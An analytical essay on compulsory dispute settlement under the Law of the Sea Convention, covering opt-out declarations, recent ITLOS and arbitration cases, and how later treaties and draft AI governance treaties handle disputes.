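The conciliators could discuss the boundary together with revenue shares, existing licences and the companies' interests, so Australia could concede on the boundary and still get legal certainty for investors. A court would have drawn a line and left the two governments to work out what to do with a gas field that lay across it.

Australia also had reasons to settle before the commission reported. Since the 1980s, international courts had mostly ignored the shape of the seabed when dividing zones within 200 miles of both coasts, so an independent panel might well have rejected Australia's argument about the trough. The report would not have bound Australia, but Timor-Leste could have quoted it in later negotiations. In July 2016 Australia had called on China to respect the South China Sea award, and walking out of a procedure under the same Convention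 a few weeks later would have looked inconsistent.

Timor-Leste needed an agreement too. Its budget depended on petroleum, its main producing field was running out, and nobody was likely to invest billions in Greater Sunrise while the boundary was in dispute. It also had bargaining power, because it could offer to drop its two arbitrations and had a right to end the 2006 treaty.

In this dispute, neither government claimed the other's land, both wanted income from a field that neither could easily develop without a settlement, and the stronger state cared about its reputation for following international law. Few other boundary disputes have all these features. China, which boycotted the South China Sea arbitration, would probably have boycotted a conciliation commission too. The commission could have continued without China, but conciliators cannot broker a deal with a state that does not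 take part.

The case also did not test the later stages of the procedure. The commission issued its report in May 2018, after the treaty was signed, so the two states never had to negotiate on the basis of conclusions that one of them disliked. Timor-Leste's success shows that compulsory conciliation can bring a reluctant government into negotiations, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens if that government then refuses to compromise.

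### No fallback for military disputes

Article 298 provides for conciliation only in disputes over boundaries and historic title. If a state excludes disputes over military activities, law enforcement or matters before the Security Council, its opponent cannot demand even a non-binding conciliators' report under that article. Article 297 separately provides for conciliation in some disputes over fisheries and research.

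In the Kerch Strait case, the arbitrators have not yet decided whether Russia's boarding of the Ukrainian ships was a military activity. If they decide it was, Ukraine will have no other compulsory procedure under the Convention for that part of its claim. Ukraine could still propose conciliation, but Russia could decline.

A weak fallback might still have been useful here. A commission could establish who fired first, or suggest rules for future encounters, without ordering either navy to do anything. But the commission would need logs, radio recordings and orders that governments keep secret, and states that would not trust a judge with these might not trust a conciliator either.

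### Release of detained ships

Article 292 offers a quick remedy when a coastal state detains a foreign ship. For certain offences, mainly illegal fishing in the EEZ and some kinds of pollution, the Convention requires the coastal state to release the ship and crew promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If it does not, the state whose flag the ship flies can take the case to a court both governments agree on, or to ITLOS if they cannot agree within ten days of the detention. ITLOS usually rules within about a month.

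The judges decide only whether the coastal state must release the ship and for how much security, and leave the national courts to decide whether the crew broke the law. This makes the procedure easier for coastal states to accept, since they can still prosecute and they get security for any fine.

An opt-out for law enforcement has not stopped prompt-release cases. Russia had such an opt-out in 2007, when Japan sued it over the *Hoshinmaru*, a fishing vessel. ITLOS ordered Russia to release the ship and cut the bond from 22 million roubles to 10 million. However, Russia had expressly accepted ITLOS's power over prompt release in its declaration. A state that had not done so could argue that its opt-out also covers Article 292, because that article is in the section of Part XV from which Article 298 allows exclusions. But a hearing about a bond is probably not a dispute about whether the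 arrest was lawful, so the opt-out would not cover it.

### A court for states, companies and a regulator

Part XI of the Convention has its own system for disputes about the international seabed, which the Convention calls the Area. An opt-out under Article 298 covers only the procedures in Part XV, so it does not affect that system. A state that has excluded every kind of dispute Article 298 lists can still be brought before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of 11 ITLOS judges.

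The International Seabed Authority regulates mining in the Area. To explore there, a company needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a state party. Under Article 187, the Chamber can hear disputes between states, between a state and the Authority, and between the parties to a contract, so a company and the Authority can sue each other. The Chamber's power to hear cases between companies and an international regulator, which the ICJ lacks, would matter for any treaty that regulates AI companies. National courts in every state party must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court.

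Article 189 limits the Chamber's control over the Authority. The Chamber has no jurisdiction over how the Authority exercises its discretionary powers and may not strike down its rules. The Chamber can decide whether the Authority broke a contract or the Convention by applying a rule in a particular case, and whether it exceeded or misused its powers. It can also award damages.

The Chamber received its first two contentious cases on 5 June 2026, three decades after the Convention entered into force.

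### Two contractors against the Authority

Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML) hold contracts to explore for polymetallic nodules, lumps on the deep seabed that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The Pacific island state of Nauru sponsors NORI, and Tonga sponsors TOML. Both companies belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

In March 2025 that firm's American subsidiary announced it would apply to mine under the law of the United States instead, which is not a party to the Convention. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, answered that "any unilateral action" would violate international law, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). A month later President Trump ordered federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining, including in international waters, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional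 Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The applications cover many of the areas in the group's contracts with the Authority, and Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that this prompted the Authority to open an inquiry in July 2025.

The remaining facts come from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). In January 2026 the Authority asked all 21 of its contractors whether they were at risk of breaching their contracts, and all said they were not. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, then picked out two contractors for closer attention. On 16 March NORI received the Commission's three further questions: whether it had helped, directly or indirectly, to appropriate any part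 of the Area outside the Convention, whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights under the contract, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders.

Instead of answering, NORI asked which procedure the Commission was following and on what legal basis. The Commission's chair replied that she could not take a position before its members had met, but the Authority kept its deadline of 31 May. NORI and TOML then sued.

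The contractors complained that the Authority had singled them out without notice and had not told them what case they had to answer. They did not ask the judges to decide whether they had broken their contracts. NORI was also worried because its 15-year contract would expire on 22 July, and the Commission investigating it also had to make a recommendation on its application for five more years.

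The Authority replied that the case was premature. It had found no breach and had so far only sent a private letter with questions. It had also offered the companies consultations in late June, which they refused. Above all, it argued that Article 189 barred the case because whether to question a contractor, and what to ask, was plainly discretionary. Its lawyers said the drafters had not wanted judges to micromanage the regulator.

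### The orders of 18 July 2026

The companies had asked for provisional measures, so the Chamber had to find only that it appeared to have jurisdiction, that the rights they claimed were plausible, and that those rights were at imminent risk of irreparable harm. It found all three and ruled unanimously.

In applying Article 189, the Chamber distinguished the Authority's decision from its treatment of the contractor while making that decision. It said it would not judge whether NORI had complied or deserved an extension. But it found that the duty to observe due process was "extraneous to the exercise by the Authority of its discretionary powers", so Article 189 did not protect the Authority if it failed to observe due process.

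The outcome for NORI was mixed:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspend the inquiry | Not granted |
| Stop the Commission from issuing or using any findings | Not granted |
| Keep the inquiry from harming NORI's extension | The Authority must follow due process in both procedures |
| Do nothing to aggravate the dispute | Granted, but binding on both sides |
| Make the companies pay the Authority's costs (requested by the Authority) | Not granted; each side pays its own |

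The Chamber also ordered the Authority to explain the procedure and the questions, so that NORI could respond "meaningfully" and within a reasonable time. NORI had not requested this as an interim measure, but it had asked for something similar in its main claim, so it got part of what it was suing for without having proved its case. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea published a parallel order for TOML, whose contract runs until January 2027. That order covers only the inquiry because TOML had no extension application pending.

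Nong Hong, of the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, defends this middle course in *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026). Hong argues that a suspension would have curtailed the Authority's supervision before the Authority had reached any conclusion, while refusing all safeguards would have risked putting its power beyond meaningful review. The Chamber acted early mainly because a company cannot get back a lost chance to be heard, as the experts may have made up their minds by the time of a final judgment.

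However, discretion and procedure are harder to separate than the orders suggest, because how much a regulator discloses before it asks a question and how long it waits for an answer are also choices about how to run an investigation. The Chamber's reasoning is strongest where it relies on the Authority's own commitments, and a contractor would have a harder case against a regulator that had made none. In March 2026 the Authority's Council, its main decision-making body, had told the Commission to ensure "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage", and the Authority did not deny that the companies had this right.

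The proceedings also nearly hurt NORI. On 29 June the Chamber's president called on both sides to avoid anything that might undermine a later order. The Authority's lawyers interpreted this call so broadly that they advised the Commission to stop considering NORI's extension, three weeks before the contract was due to expire. NORI then had to ask the Chamber to confirm that the extension could go ahead. The Commission decided to proceed although the president's call was still in effect, and NORI withdrew its request.

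### Since the orders

On 20 July, two days after the orders, the Council approved a five-year extension for NORI from 22 July (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Many delegates insisted that this did not limit what the Authority could do if the inquiry found a breach (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 20 July 2026*, 2026). The Authority said that it would continue to carry out its mandate and that the orders left the merits open (Ocean Mining Intel, *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders*). Both sides had until 31 August to report to the Chamber on how they were complying. The Chamber has not yet ruled on the merits.

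On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected the US government to decide by mid-December on its applications for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). At the Authority's July session, delegates discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences of mining outside the Convention.

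An opinion of that kind would not bind the United States, and the Chamber cannot hear a case against it. The Chamber also has no obvious jurisdiction over an American subsidiary that has no contract with the Authority. It could decide whether NORI and TOML broke their own contracts by helping that subsidiary, and the Authority could then penalise them or end the contracts. That threat deters the group only as long as it values its contracts with the Authority more than a US permit.

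## Which states have opted out, and how has the system performed?

By June 2026 the Convention had 172 parties (171 states and the European Union), according to the International Seabed Authority's *Madam Secretary-General shares main advancements in the work of the ISA* (2026). Forty-five of them had a declaration under Article 298 in force, slightly more than Fıratlı's count of 43. Almost three quarters of the parties had excluded no disputes.

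The total combines the 43 declarations that ITLOS publishes with two from the Dutch government's treaty database, Indonesia's exclusion of boundary disputes in April 2024 and Cambodia's declaration of February 2026. The database also shows that Malaysia no longer has the boundary exclusion it made in 2019. ITLOS describes the texts in its *Declarations of States Parties* as a courtesy and refers readers to the United Nations Treaty Collection for the official list.

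### What states exclude

Some governments refuse every binding procedure for a subject, while others refuse only certain courts or types of arbitration.

| Subject | States refusing every binding procedure | States refusing only some forums |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and historic claims | 30 | 9 |
| Military activities | 23 | 6 |
| Law enforcement linked to fisheries and research | 22 | 6 |
| Matters before the Security Council | 19 | 6 |

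Fifteen states refuse every binding procedure for all four subjects, counting Argentina, which partly withdrew its opt-out in the *Libertad* affair. Another twelve exclude only boundaries or historic claims. Boundaries are probably the most common exclusion because any state with a neighbour can have a boundary dispute, whereas many parties have small navies or none and so have less reason to exclude military activities.

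At least one entry in the right-hand column is in effect a complete opt-out. Slovenia has chosen Annex VII arbitration as its only forum, but it refuses Annex VII arbitration for every subject in Article 298. No tribunal can therefore hear a dispute on those subjects against Slovenia without its consent.

The most widely joined of the four 1958 conventions has 63 parties, while the optional protocol on disputes has 38, according to *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (Chandrasekhara Rao and Gautier, 2018). By contrast, 127 parties to the 1982 Convention accept binding settlement without any exclusion under Article 298. Some presumably chose this deliberately, but others, including several landlocked states, may be bound only because they did nothing.

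### Which courts they choose

Only 57 parties, a third of the total, have made a forum declaration under Article 287. This counts the 56 on ITLOS's page and Luxembourg, which accepted ITLOS in April 2024. Many name more than one forum:

- 44 name ITLOS, though three of these accepted it for a single dispute and one only for cases about its detained ships.
- 30 name the ICJ.
- 12 name special arbitration under Annex VIII.
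- 11 name Annex VII arbitration.

Cuba and Guinea-Bissau name no forum and only reject the ICJ.

ITLOS is the most popular choice among the states that chose a forum, but most pairs of states would still have to go to arbitration. The 172 parties form 14,706 possible pairs. In only about 940 of these, or 6 per cent, both states have accepted ITLOS for disputes in general or both have accepted the ICJ. Almost all the others default to arbitration by a temporary tribunal under Annex VII.

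### Do powerful states opt out more?

Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the Convention, and all four have opted out of at least part of its compulsory dispute settlement. The fifth, the United States, has said which disputes it would exclude if it joined.

| State | Boundaries and historic claims | Military activities | Law enforcement | Security Council matters |
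|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Russia | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, in wording too broad for Article 298 | Excluded |
| France | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| United Kingdom | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| United States (if it joined) | Would exclude | Would exclude, and decide alone what is military | Would exclude | Would exclude |

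None of the four members that are parties to the Convention has chosen ITLOS as a general forum either, and China and France have chosen no forum.

Four states are too few to test the claim, but the G20, a group of large economies, provides a larger sample. Seventeen of its member countries are parties to the Convention, and 12 of those (71 per cent) have opted out of compulsory settlement for at least one category of dispute. Among the other 154 states, 33 (21 per cent) have done so. The difference is proportionally larger for military activities, which nine of the 17 (53 per cent) exclude entirely or in part, compared with 14 of the 154 (9 per cent).

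Large economies opt out more often, but power may not be the reason. They tend to have longer coasts, more neighbours and bigger navies, so they have more disputes to worry about. They also have more lawyers to notice that they can opt out. Five of the 17 large economies (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan and South Africa) have excluded nothing. Japan has been a defendant once and India twice.

Some states seem to opt out because they have been sued. The United Kingdom, Singapore, and Trinidad and Tobago made their declarations after another state had taken them to arbitration, and Kenya made its first declaration while Somalia's case against it was pending. A government that has never faced a claim may see little point in making a declaration.

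### What the United States would add

UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause* quotes the declaration that the United States would make on joining the Convention. The United States would refuse binding settlement, including by the Seabed Disputes Chamber, for every subject in Article 298. It would also consent to the Convention only on the understanding that each party has "the exclusive right to determine" whether its own activities are military, without review.

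That condition would turn an opt-out into a self-judging security clause. It conflicts with tribunals' power to rule on their own jurisdiction, and probably with the ban on reservations. A tribunal could disregard the condition and apply the ordinary exclusion, but the United States could reply that it never agreed to join on those terms. This is presumably why the text refers to US consent.

The condition would also benefit opponents of the United States, because it covers "each State Party". If every party accepted that reading, Russia could have ended the case over the Ukrainian naval vessels by declaring the whole incident military, including the criminal trial. The United States would be certain that no foreign judge could examine its naval operations, but it would lose the chance to challenge another navy's conduct whenever that navy's government called it military.

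### The cases so far

States had brought 15 arbitrations under Annex VII by 5 June 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), which administered all but the Southern Bluefin Tuna case. That is about one every two years since 1994. Argentina's claim over the Falklands came after the June 2026 count.

In six of the 15 cases, the defendant already had an opt-out declaration when the case began. Russia was the defendant in three of these, and China, Ghana and the United Kingdom (over Chagos) in one each. States with opt-outs have therefore been defendants in a larger share of cases than their share of the membership. This may be because governments with more disputes are more likely both to opt out and to be sued.

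No exclusion under Article 298 has ever disposed of a whole Annex VII case. In two of the six cases, an exclusion removed part of the subject matter: the standoff at Second Thomas Shoal in one, and the first part of the Kerch Strait encounter in the other. Judged by these cases alone, opt-outs appear to have limited effect.

The record of filed cases leaves out disputes that exclusions may have kept from being filed. Three Annex VII tribunals have drawn a sea boundary, in cases against Trinidad and Tobago, Suriname, and India, and none of those states had excluded boundary disputes at the time. No claimant has used Annex VII to obtain a boundary with a state that had excluded them. An exclusion also restricts the state that makes it. In 2014 Ghana withdrew its own boundary exclusion so that it could sue Côte d'Ivoire.

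ITLOS has had a different mix of cases. Of the first 25 listed in ITLOS's *Citations*, nine were requests for the prompt release of a ship or crew, and seven were requests for interim orders before an arbitral tribunal was ready. Four were full claims about how a state had treated a foreign ship, and only two were boundary cases. The other three were two advisory opinions and a dispute between Chile and the European Union over swordfish, which ended after nine years without a judgment.

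The docket has since become more varied. ITLOS's *President Heidar reports to the Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (2026) announced three new cases. Two were the mining contractors' claims against the seabed authority. The third was a boundary dispute that Ghana and Togo jointly submitted, for which ITLOS agreed to form a chamber of seven judges.

Compulsory conciliation now has a second case. On 15 September 2026, Cambodia and Thailand opened proceedings in Singapore over their overlapping claims in the Gulf of Thailand (Sato 2026, *Bridging the Gulf?*). Deadly clashes had broken out along their land border the year before, and Thailand had ended a bilateral memorandum on the maritime claims earlier in 2026. Cambodia could not sue because Thailand excludes boundary disputes.

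Cambodia had itself excluded boundary disputes when it ratified the Convention in February 2026, but it withdrew that part of its declaration on 26 May. It probably did so because a state cannot bring a dispute it has excluded, and Thailand might have used that rule to resist conciliation.

### How long cases take

A request for an interim order gets an answer within weeks, while a contested arbitration can take most of a decade.

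| Proceeding | Time from filing to decision |
|---|---|
| Ukraine v. Russia, naval vessels (interim order, 2019) | 39 days |
| Argentina v. United Kingdom (interim order refused, 2026) | 46 days |
| Philippines v. China (final award, 2016) | About 3½ years |
| Ireland v. United Kingdom, MOX plant | More than 6½ years, no ruling on the discharges |
| Ukraine v. Russia, naval vessels (arbitration) | Pending after 7 years and 8 months |
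| Ukraine v. Russia, coastal rights (final award, 2026) | 9 years and 7 months |

The short times are typical of interim orders, which require only *prima facie* jurisdiction. In six earlier sets of proceedings between 1999 and 2015, the decision came 20 to 31 days after the first procedural order, according to dates published by ITLOS.

The coastal rights case took more than nine years. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's chronology, Ukraine filed its claim in September 2016, and the tribunal decided most of Russia's objections to jurisdiction in February 2020. Ukraine then took 15 months to rewrite its case around the remaining claims. Further written arguments lasted until December 2023. During that time the tribunal twice extended the timetable at Russia's request, and the arbitrator Russia had appointed died. The hearing was held in autumn 2024, and the tribunal issued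 the award a year and a half later.

The tribunal spent more than a third of the total time deciding which claims it could hear, before it settled the status of the Sea of Azov. Exclusions thus add delay even when they do not apply. But Ukraine also contributed to the delay, because it asked for one change to the timetable and initially filed claims that depended on who owned Crimea.

### Do losing states comply?

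The system's compliance rate depends heavily on what counts as compliance. The Convention has no body that monitors whether states carry out rulings, and many rulings are hard to classify as obeyed or disobeyed. The coastal rights award, for example, did not order Russia to do anything. Russia settled the *Arctic Sunrise* award for half the amount, which is non-compliance under a strict definition, but the Netherlands still received money from a government that had boycotted the case.

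Three orders to release ships are easier to compare. In December 2012 Ghana let the *Libertad* leave within days of the order. Russia took months to return the *Arctic Sunrise* and the Ukrainian naval vessels. All the ships eventually went home, so states complied with all three orders if late releases count, but with only one if they don't.

China's rejection of the South China Sea award is the system's clearest failure, but it is a poor guide to the average case because the stakes were unusually high and China had refused to take part from the start. Governments should find it easier to carry out a boundary judgment when both want a settled boundary so that oil companies can invest. The famous cases may make non-compliance look more common than it is, since few people follow what happens after an ordinary ruling.

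### An ordinary case: the *Heroic Idun*

In August 2022 the *Heroic Idun*, a very large tanker under the flag of the Marshall Islands, was waiting to load crude oil off Nigeria. According to *ITLOS Ruling* (Smith, 2026), a shipping lawyer's account of the case, a small Nigerian navy vessel approached one evening with its identification system switched off. The captain feared that it carried pirates and took the tanker further out to sea.

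Nigeria suspected the tanker of trying to load oil without permission and of raising a false piracy alarm to escape. It asked Equatorial Guinea, partly by WhatsApp, to arrest the ship. Two days later, a warship from Equatorial Guinea intercepted the tanker in the EEZ of a third country, São Tomé and Príncipe. Its crew said they had "orders to shoot" and forced the tanker into port.

Equatorial Guinea held the ship and its 26 crew for 92 days and fined the captain €2,000,132. The owners paid, but Equatorial Guinea handed the ship and crew over to Nigeria instead of releasing them. The crew went free only with a plea bargain in May 2023, about nine months after the arrest.

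The Marshall Islands sued Equatorial Guinea. Neither country had made a forum declaration, so the default was Annex VII arbitration, but both agreed to send the case to a special chamber of ITLOS. Equatorial Guinea had excluded only boundary and historic disputes. If it had also excluded military activities, it could have argued that a warship's threat to fire was a military activity. The *Arctic Sunrise* and Kerch Strait decisions suggest that this argument would probably have failed, because the case concerned a civilian ship held for alleged violations of shipping law, but it would have made the case longer and more expensive.

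On 27 May 2026 the chamber ruled unanimously for the Marshall Islands. Ships have freedom of navigation in an EEZ, and generally only the flag state may exercise authority over them there. Equatorial Guinea argued that it had acted under regional arrangements against piracy, but the chamber answered that the duty to cooperate against piracy "does not provide an autonomous basis for seizure", so a state must still meet the Convention's conditions for boarding or seizing a ship. The chamber also found no valid basis for fining a foreign ship just for crossing the EEZ.

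The sailors did not have to try Equatorial Guinea's courts first. The chamber held that the usual rule on local remedies does not apply when people are in a country only because it brought them there unlawfully, as Equatorial Guinea had done with the sailors.

The chamber awarded more than €14 million, the largest sum in the history of ITLOS. This included $5.9 million for lost hire, just under $4.2 million for the crew's suffering (about $160,000 each), and the fine. Smith, writing eleven weeks after the judgment, reports no payment. Under the judgment, the crew also get nothing from Nigeria, which held them for more than twice as long but was not a party to the case.

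### Minor disputes or a wider effect?

One reading of this record is that Part XV works for disputes that governments can accept losing. Much of the early ITLOS docket concerned individual ships. A wrongful arrest can ruin a shipowner and detain sailors for months, but it rarely threatens a government. States can exclude the subjects they care about most, large economies do so more often, and China rejected the most famous award against it.

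The arbitrations fit this reading less well. They include the South China Sea, Chagos and two cases between countries at war. The tribunals ruled on parts of these conflicts without resolving them. Russia defended one case to the end over nearly a decade, even after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it probably thought the result mattered.

The other reading is that the possibility of a lawsuit changes how governments behave before anyone files one. A foreign ministry that knows a neighbour can sue may drop a weak claim, assess a project properly or negotiate sooner. If so, the system has more effect than the number of cases suggests. There is some support for this reading in the declarations of Kenya and Argentina, which changed them when particular disputes made litigation likely or useful, evidently because they thought that access to a tribunal affected their position.

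A low caseload does not show whether the system works, because states may file few cases either when the rules deter violations or when victims expect nothing from a judgment. A better test would compare how a state treats its neighbours before and after it opts out, but the results would be difficult to interpret because governments often opt out when they already expect disputes.

The wider effect is most plausible where a government could lose money, investors or its reputation with partners because of a ruling, as Australia could in the Timor Sea. It is much less plausible where the government thinks its security or territory is at stake, as China does in the South China Sea.

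## Has the model been copied, and what do AI treaty texts say about disputes?

Governments have reused Part XV in about a dozen later treaties, all of them about the sea. The AI treaties and drafts published so far either leave disputes to negotiation or give them to a council of governments.

### How other treaties borrow Part XV

The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that cross between an EEZ and the high seas, and species such as tuna that migrate long distances. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *International Agreements Conferring Jurisdiction on the Tribunal* reproduces the agreement's dispute clauses. Article 30 applies Part XV of the Convention, with the necessary changes, to any dispute between the parties about the agreement, "whether or not they are also Parties to the Convention".

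A state that has chosen a forum under the Convention keeps that choice for disputes under the Fish Stocks Agreement unless it chooses a different one for them. A state outside the Convention can file its own declaration choosing a forum, and if it files none, Annex VII arbitration applies by default. The United States, which has never joined the Convention, joined the agreement in 1996 and chose special arbitration under Annex VIII.

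Article 30 also lets tribunals rule on disputes about regional fisheries treaties for these stocks, if the states involved are parties to both. A tribunal under the Convention alone cannot find a breach of another treaty, a limit that Ireland faced in the MOX Plant case. Australia and New Zealand would have had a much stronger argument for jurisdiction in the Southern Bluefin Tuna case if the agreement had bound them and Japan in 1999. But it entered into force only in December 2001, the year after they lost.

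Coastal states kept the automatic limit that protects their fishing decisions in the EEZ. As a concession, states outside the Convention may declare that ITLOS cannot issue interim orders without their agreement while an arbitral tribunal is being formed.

Several regional fisheries treaties have since copied the clause. The most interesting for AI is a 2018 agreement on the central Arctic Ocean, whose ten parties include China, Russia and the United States. They agreed not to let their ships fish commercially in the high seas there until they know more about the stocks, and they accepted the Fish Stocks Agreement's dispute rules. These three powers have thus accepted compulsory settlement together at least once, for a precautionary limit on an activity that had not yet begun. They gave up little, because ice had kept fishing fleets out anyway.

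Some treaties changed the design in ways that address its weaknesses. Under a 1996 protocol on dumping waste at sea, a state can require its consent before a dispute with it over two general principles goes to arbitration, but only if it gives notice when it joins. It therefore cannot wait until the day before a lawsuit to opt out, as Article 298 allows. The fisheries convention for the north-west Atlantic lets the two sides send a dispute to an expert panel first. The panel's recommendation is not binding, but if the case then goes to a tribunal, both sides must normally apply the recommendation until the tribunal acts.

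States do not always accept binding settlement, even in treaties about the sea. Two fisheries treaties adopted in Rome, in 1993 and 2009, allow a dispute to go to a court or to arbitration only if every party to the dispute consents.

### What the 2023 agreement changed

The 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas and the international seabed entered into force on 17 January 2026. Its Article 60 also uses Part XV, but with more detailed instructions.

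The Fish Stocks Agreement has no express rule on opt-out declarations. Under the 2023 agreement, a state's declaration under Article 298 of the Convention, such as one excluding military disputes, carries over automatically unless the state files a different one. States outside the Convention may choose from the same four forums, with the same default, and exclude the same subjects.

The agreement also expressly bars disputes over land, a limit that tribunals had only inferred from the Convention, as in the Chagos case. It gives courts no jurisdiction over a dispute that "necessarily involves the concurrent consideration" of sovereignty over land, or of whether an area of sea falls within national jurisdiction. Governments with contested claims can therefore join without risking a ruling on those claims under the agreement. But the same paragraph leaves jurisdiction under the Convention intact,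 so a state could still bring a case like the Philippines' case against China.

Another addition lets the parties' conference ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea whether a proposal the conference is considering complies with the agreement. The conference can request an urgent answer. The tribunal's opinion would not be binding, but it could settle a legal doubt before any state broke a rule.

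These treaties show that a state can accept Part XV without joining the Convention, and that drafters can adjust it to a new subject. They are weaker evidence that Part XV would work outside the law of the sea, because most of their parties had already accepted it once. The tribunal's list also includes only treaties that give the tribunal a role, so it would miss a treaty in another field that copied the structure with different courts.

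Large environmental treaties have often had weaker dispute procedures. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, a state has to answer a claim at the ICJ or before arbitrators only if it has filed a declaration accepting this. Without such declarations, one side can demand conciliation after a year, but the result is not binding.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Under Article 29, parties must try to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference of the Parties, the body in which they meet. The clause does not allow one party to take another to a court or tribunal without the other's consent.

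The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, note that it also makes exceptions for activities before deployment, which would include much of model training. These exclusions limit what parties must do, unlike an opt-out under Article 298, which only exempts some disputes from compulsory settlement.

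The Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to declare how it will deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway and the European Union declared that they would apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures". Governments can choose how they regulate companies, but the convention has no binding court that they could accept or refuse by declaration.

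The weak dispute clause may matter less here than it would in an arms control treaty. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes the convention's focus as human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention's duties mostly concern how a government protects people under its own authority, so a breach would rarely cause another state a direct loss.

The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Only the European Union, which is not a member state, had ratified it, in May 2026.

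### A council instead of a court

Two drafts from 2025, both by people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have much more detailed procedures. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as a likely cause of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's governance team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

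Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips. Their dispute clauses, both numbered Article XI, are almost identical.

Suppose one government suspects another of a banned training run in a hidden data centre. It notifies the other government, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the first government can ask the treaty's Executive Council for an inspection. If the Council approves one, the suspected government has 24 hours to open the site.

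If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities.

The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which gives a government ten days to answer a request for clarification. The commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website explains that this was cut to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and that even five may be too long. Scher and colleagues hope the timetable is short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before using force.

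The first steps would be much faster than anything under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, where even an interim order takes weeks. But Article XI sets no deadline for the Council to decide whether a violation occurred. That is probably the hardest step, so a dispute could move quickly for five days and then stall.

The two drafts differ most over who sits on the Council. The book's Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It decides most questions by majority, so neither the United States nor China could block a finding alone. In the MIRI paper, those two countries are the only initial members and inspections need consensus, so either could stop an inspection of its own data centres.

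Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council on the grounds that it reflects which countries lead in AI and can respond faster. The United States and China may find this version easier to accept, but it gives other states little protection against either of them. The two countries would also run their own verification, partly through their intelligence services, so a veto would not stop one from gathering evidence about the other.

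Neither draft excludes military activities. The MIRI paper instead allows different inspection methods at sensitive sites, such as more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This lets a government keep some secrets, but the site stays under the treaty and a dispute about it can still go to the Council. The paper concedes that such differences could make the agreement look unfair.

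The larger difference from Part XV is that governments rather than judges decide whether a state has broken the rules. If there is "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence, a party can also take Protective Actions before any ruling, and the Council reviews them afterwards. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Article XI of the drafts does not mention the ICJ, which the Chemical Weapons Convention mentions as an option when both sides agree.

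The book calls its treaty text illustrative and describes its authors as "not well-versed in international law". It would be unfair to judge the text as a finished treaty, but it shows which institutions they thought important enough to include.

### Negotiation, protocols and treaty-following agents

An earlier draft gives a state with a complaint less recourse. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems, both civilian and military, above the same threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Article XII only requires the states in a dispute to consult and settle it by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose. Miotti gives no reason for this and groups the clause with signature and ratification under "logistics". Governments would also have to report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, where five countries have a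 veto.

Villalobos and Maas argue for a framework convention, a treaty that starts with broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. They expect governments to accept vague duties sooner. They want firm rules from the start only where governments already agree, for example on banning certain kinds of AI. They also want an institution that can verify compliance immediately, and market access as a reward for following the rules. They do not propose a procedure for disputes.

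Negotiators who left that procedure to a protocol might wait a long time for it. By Villalobos and Maas's count, the Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention did, although the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer followed its own convention by only four months. The unused optional protocol of 1958 is another discouraging precedent.

A more unusual proposal would prevent some disputes by changing the AI systems themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. Governments could still disagree about what the treaty means, and the article considers special arbitral or judicial bodies to decide such questions. Their rulings could take effect quickly if governments updated the agents to follow them. However, the proposal works only if the agents follow treaties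 reliably and each government can check that the other has not deployed agents without this restriction.

### The texts side by side

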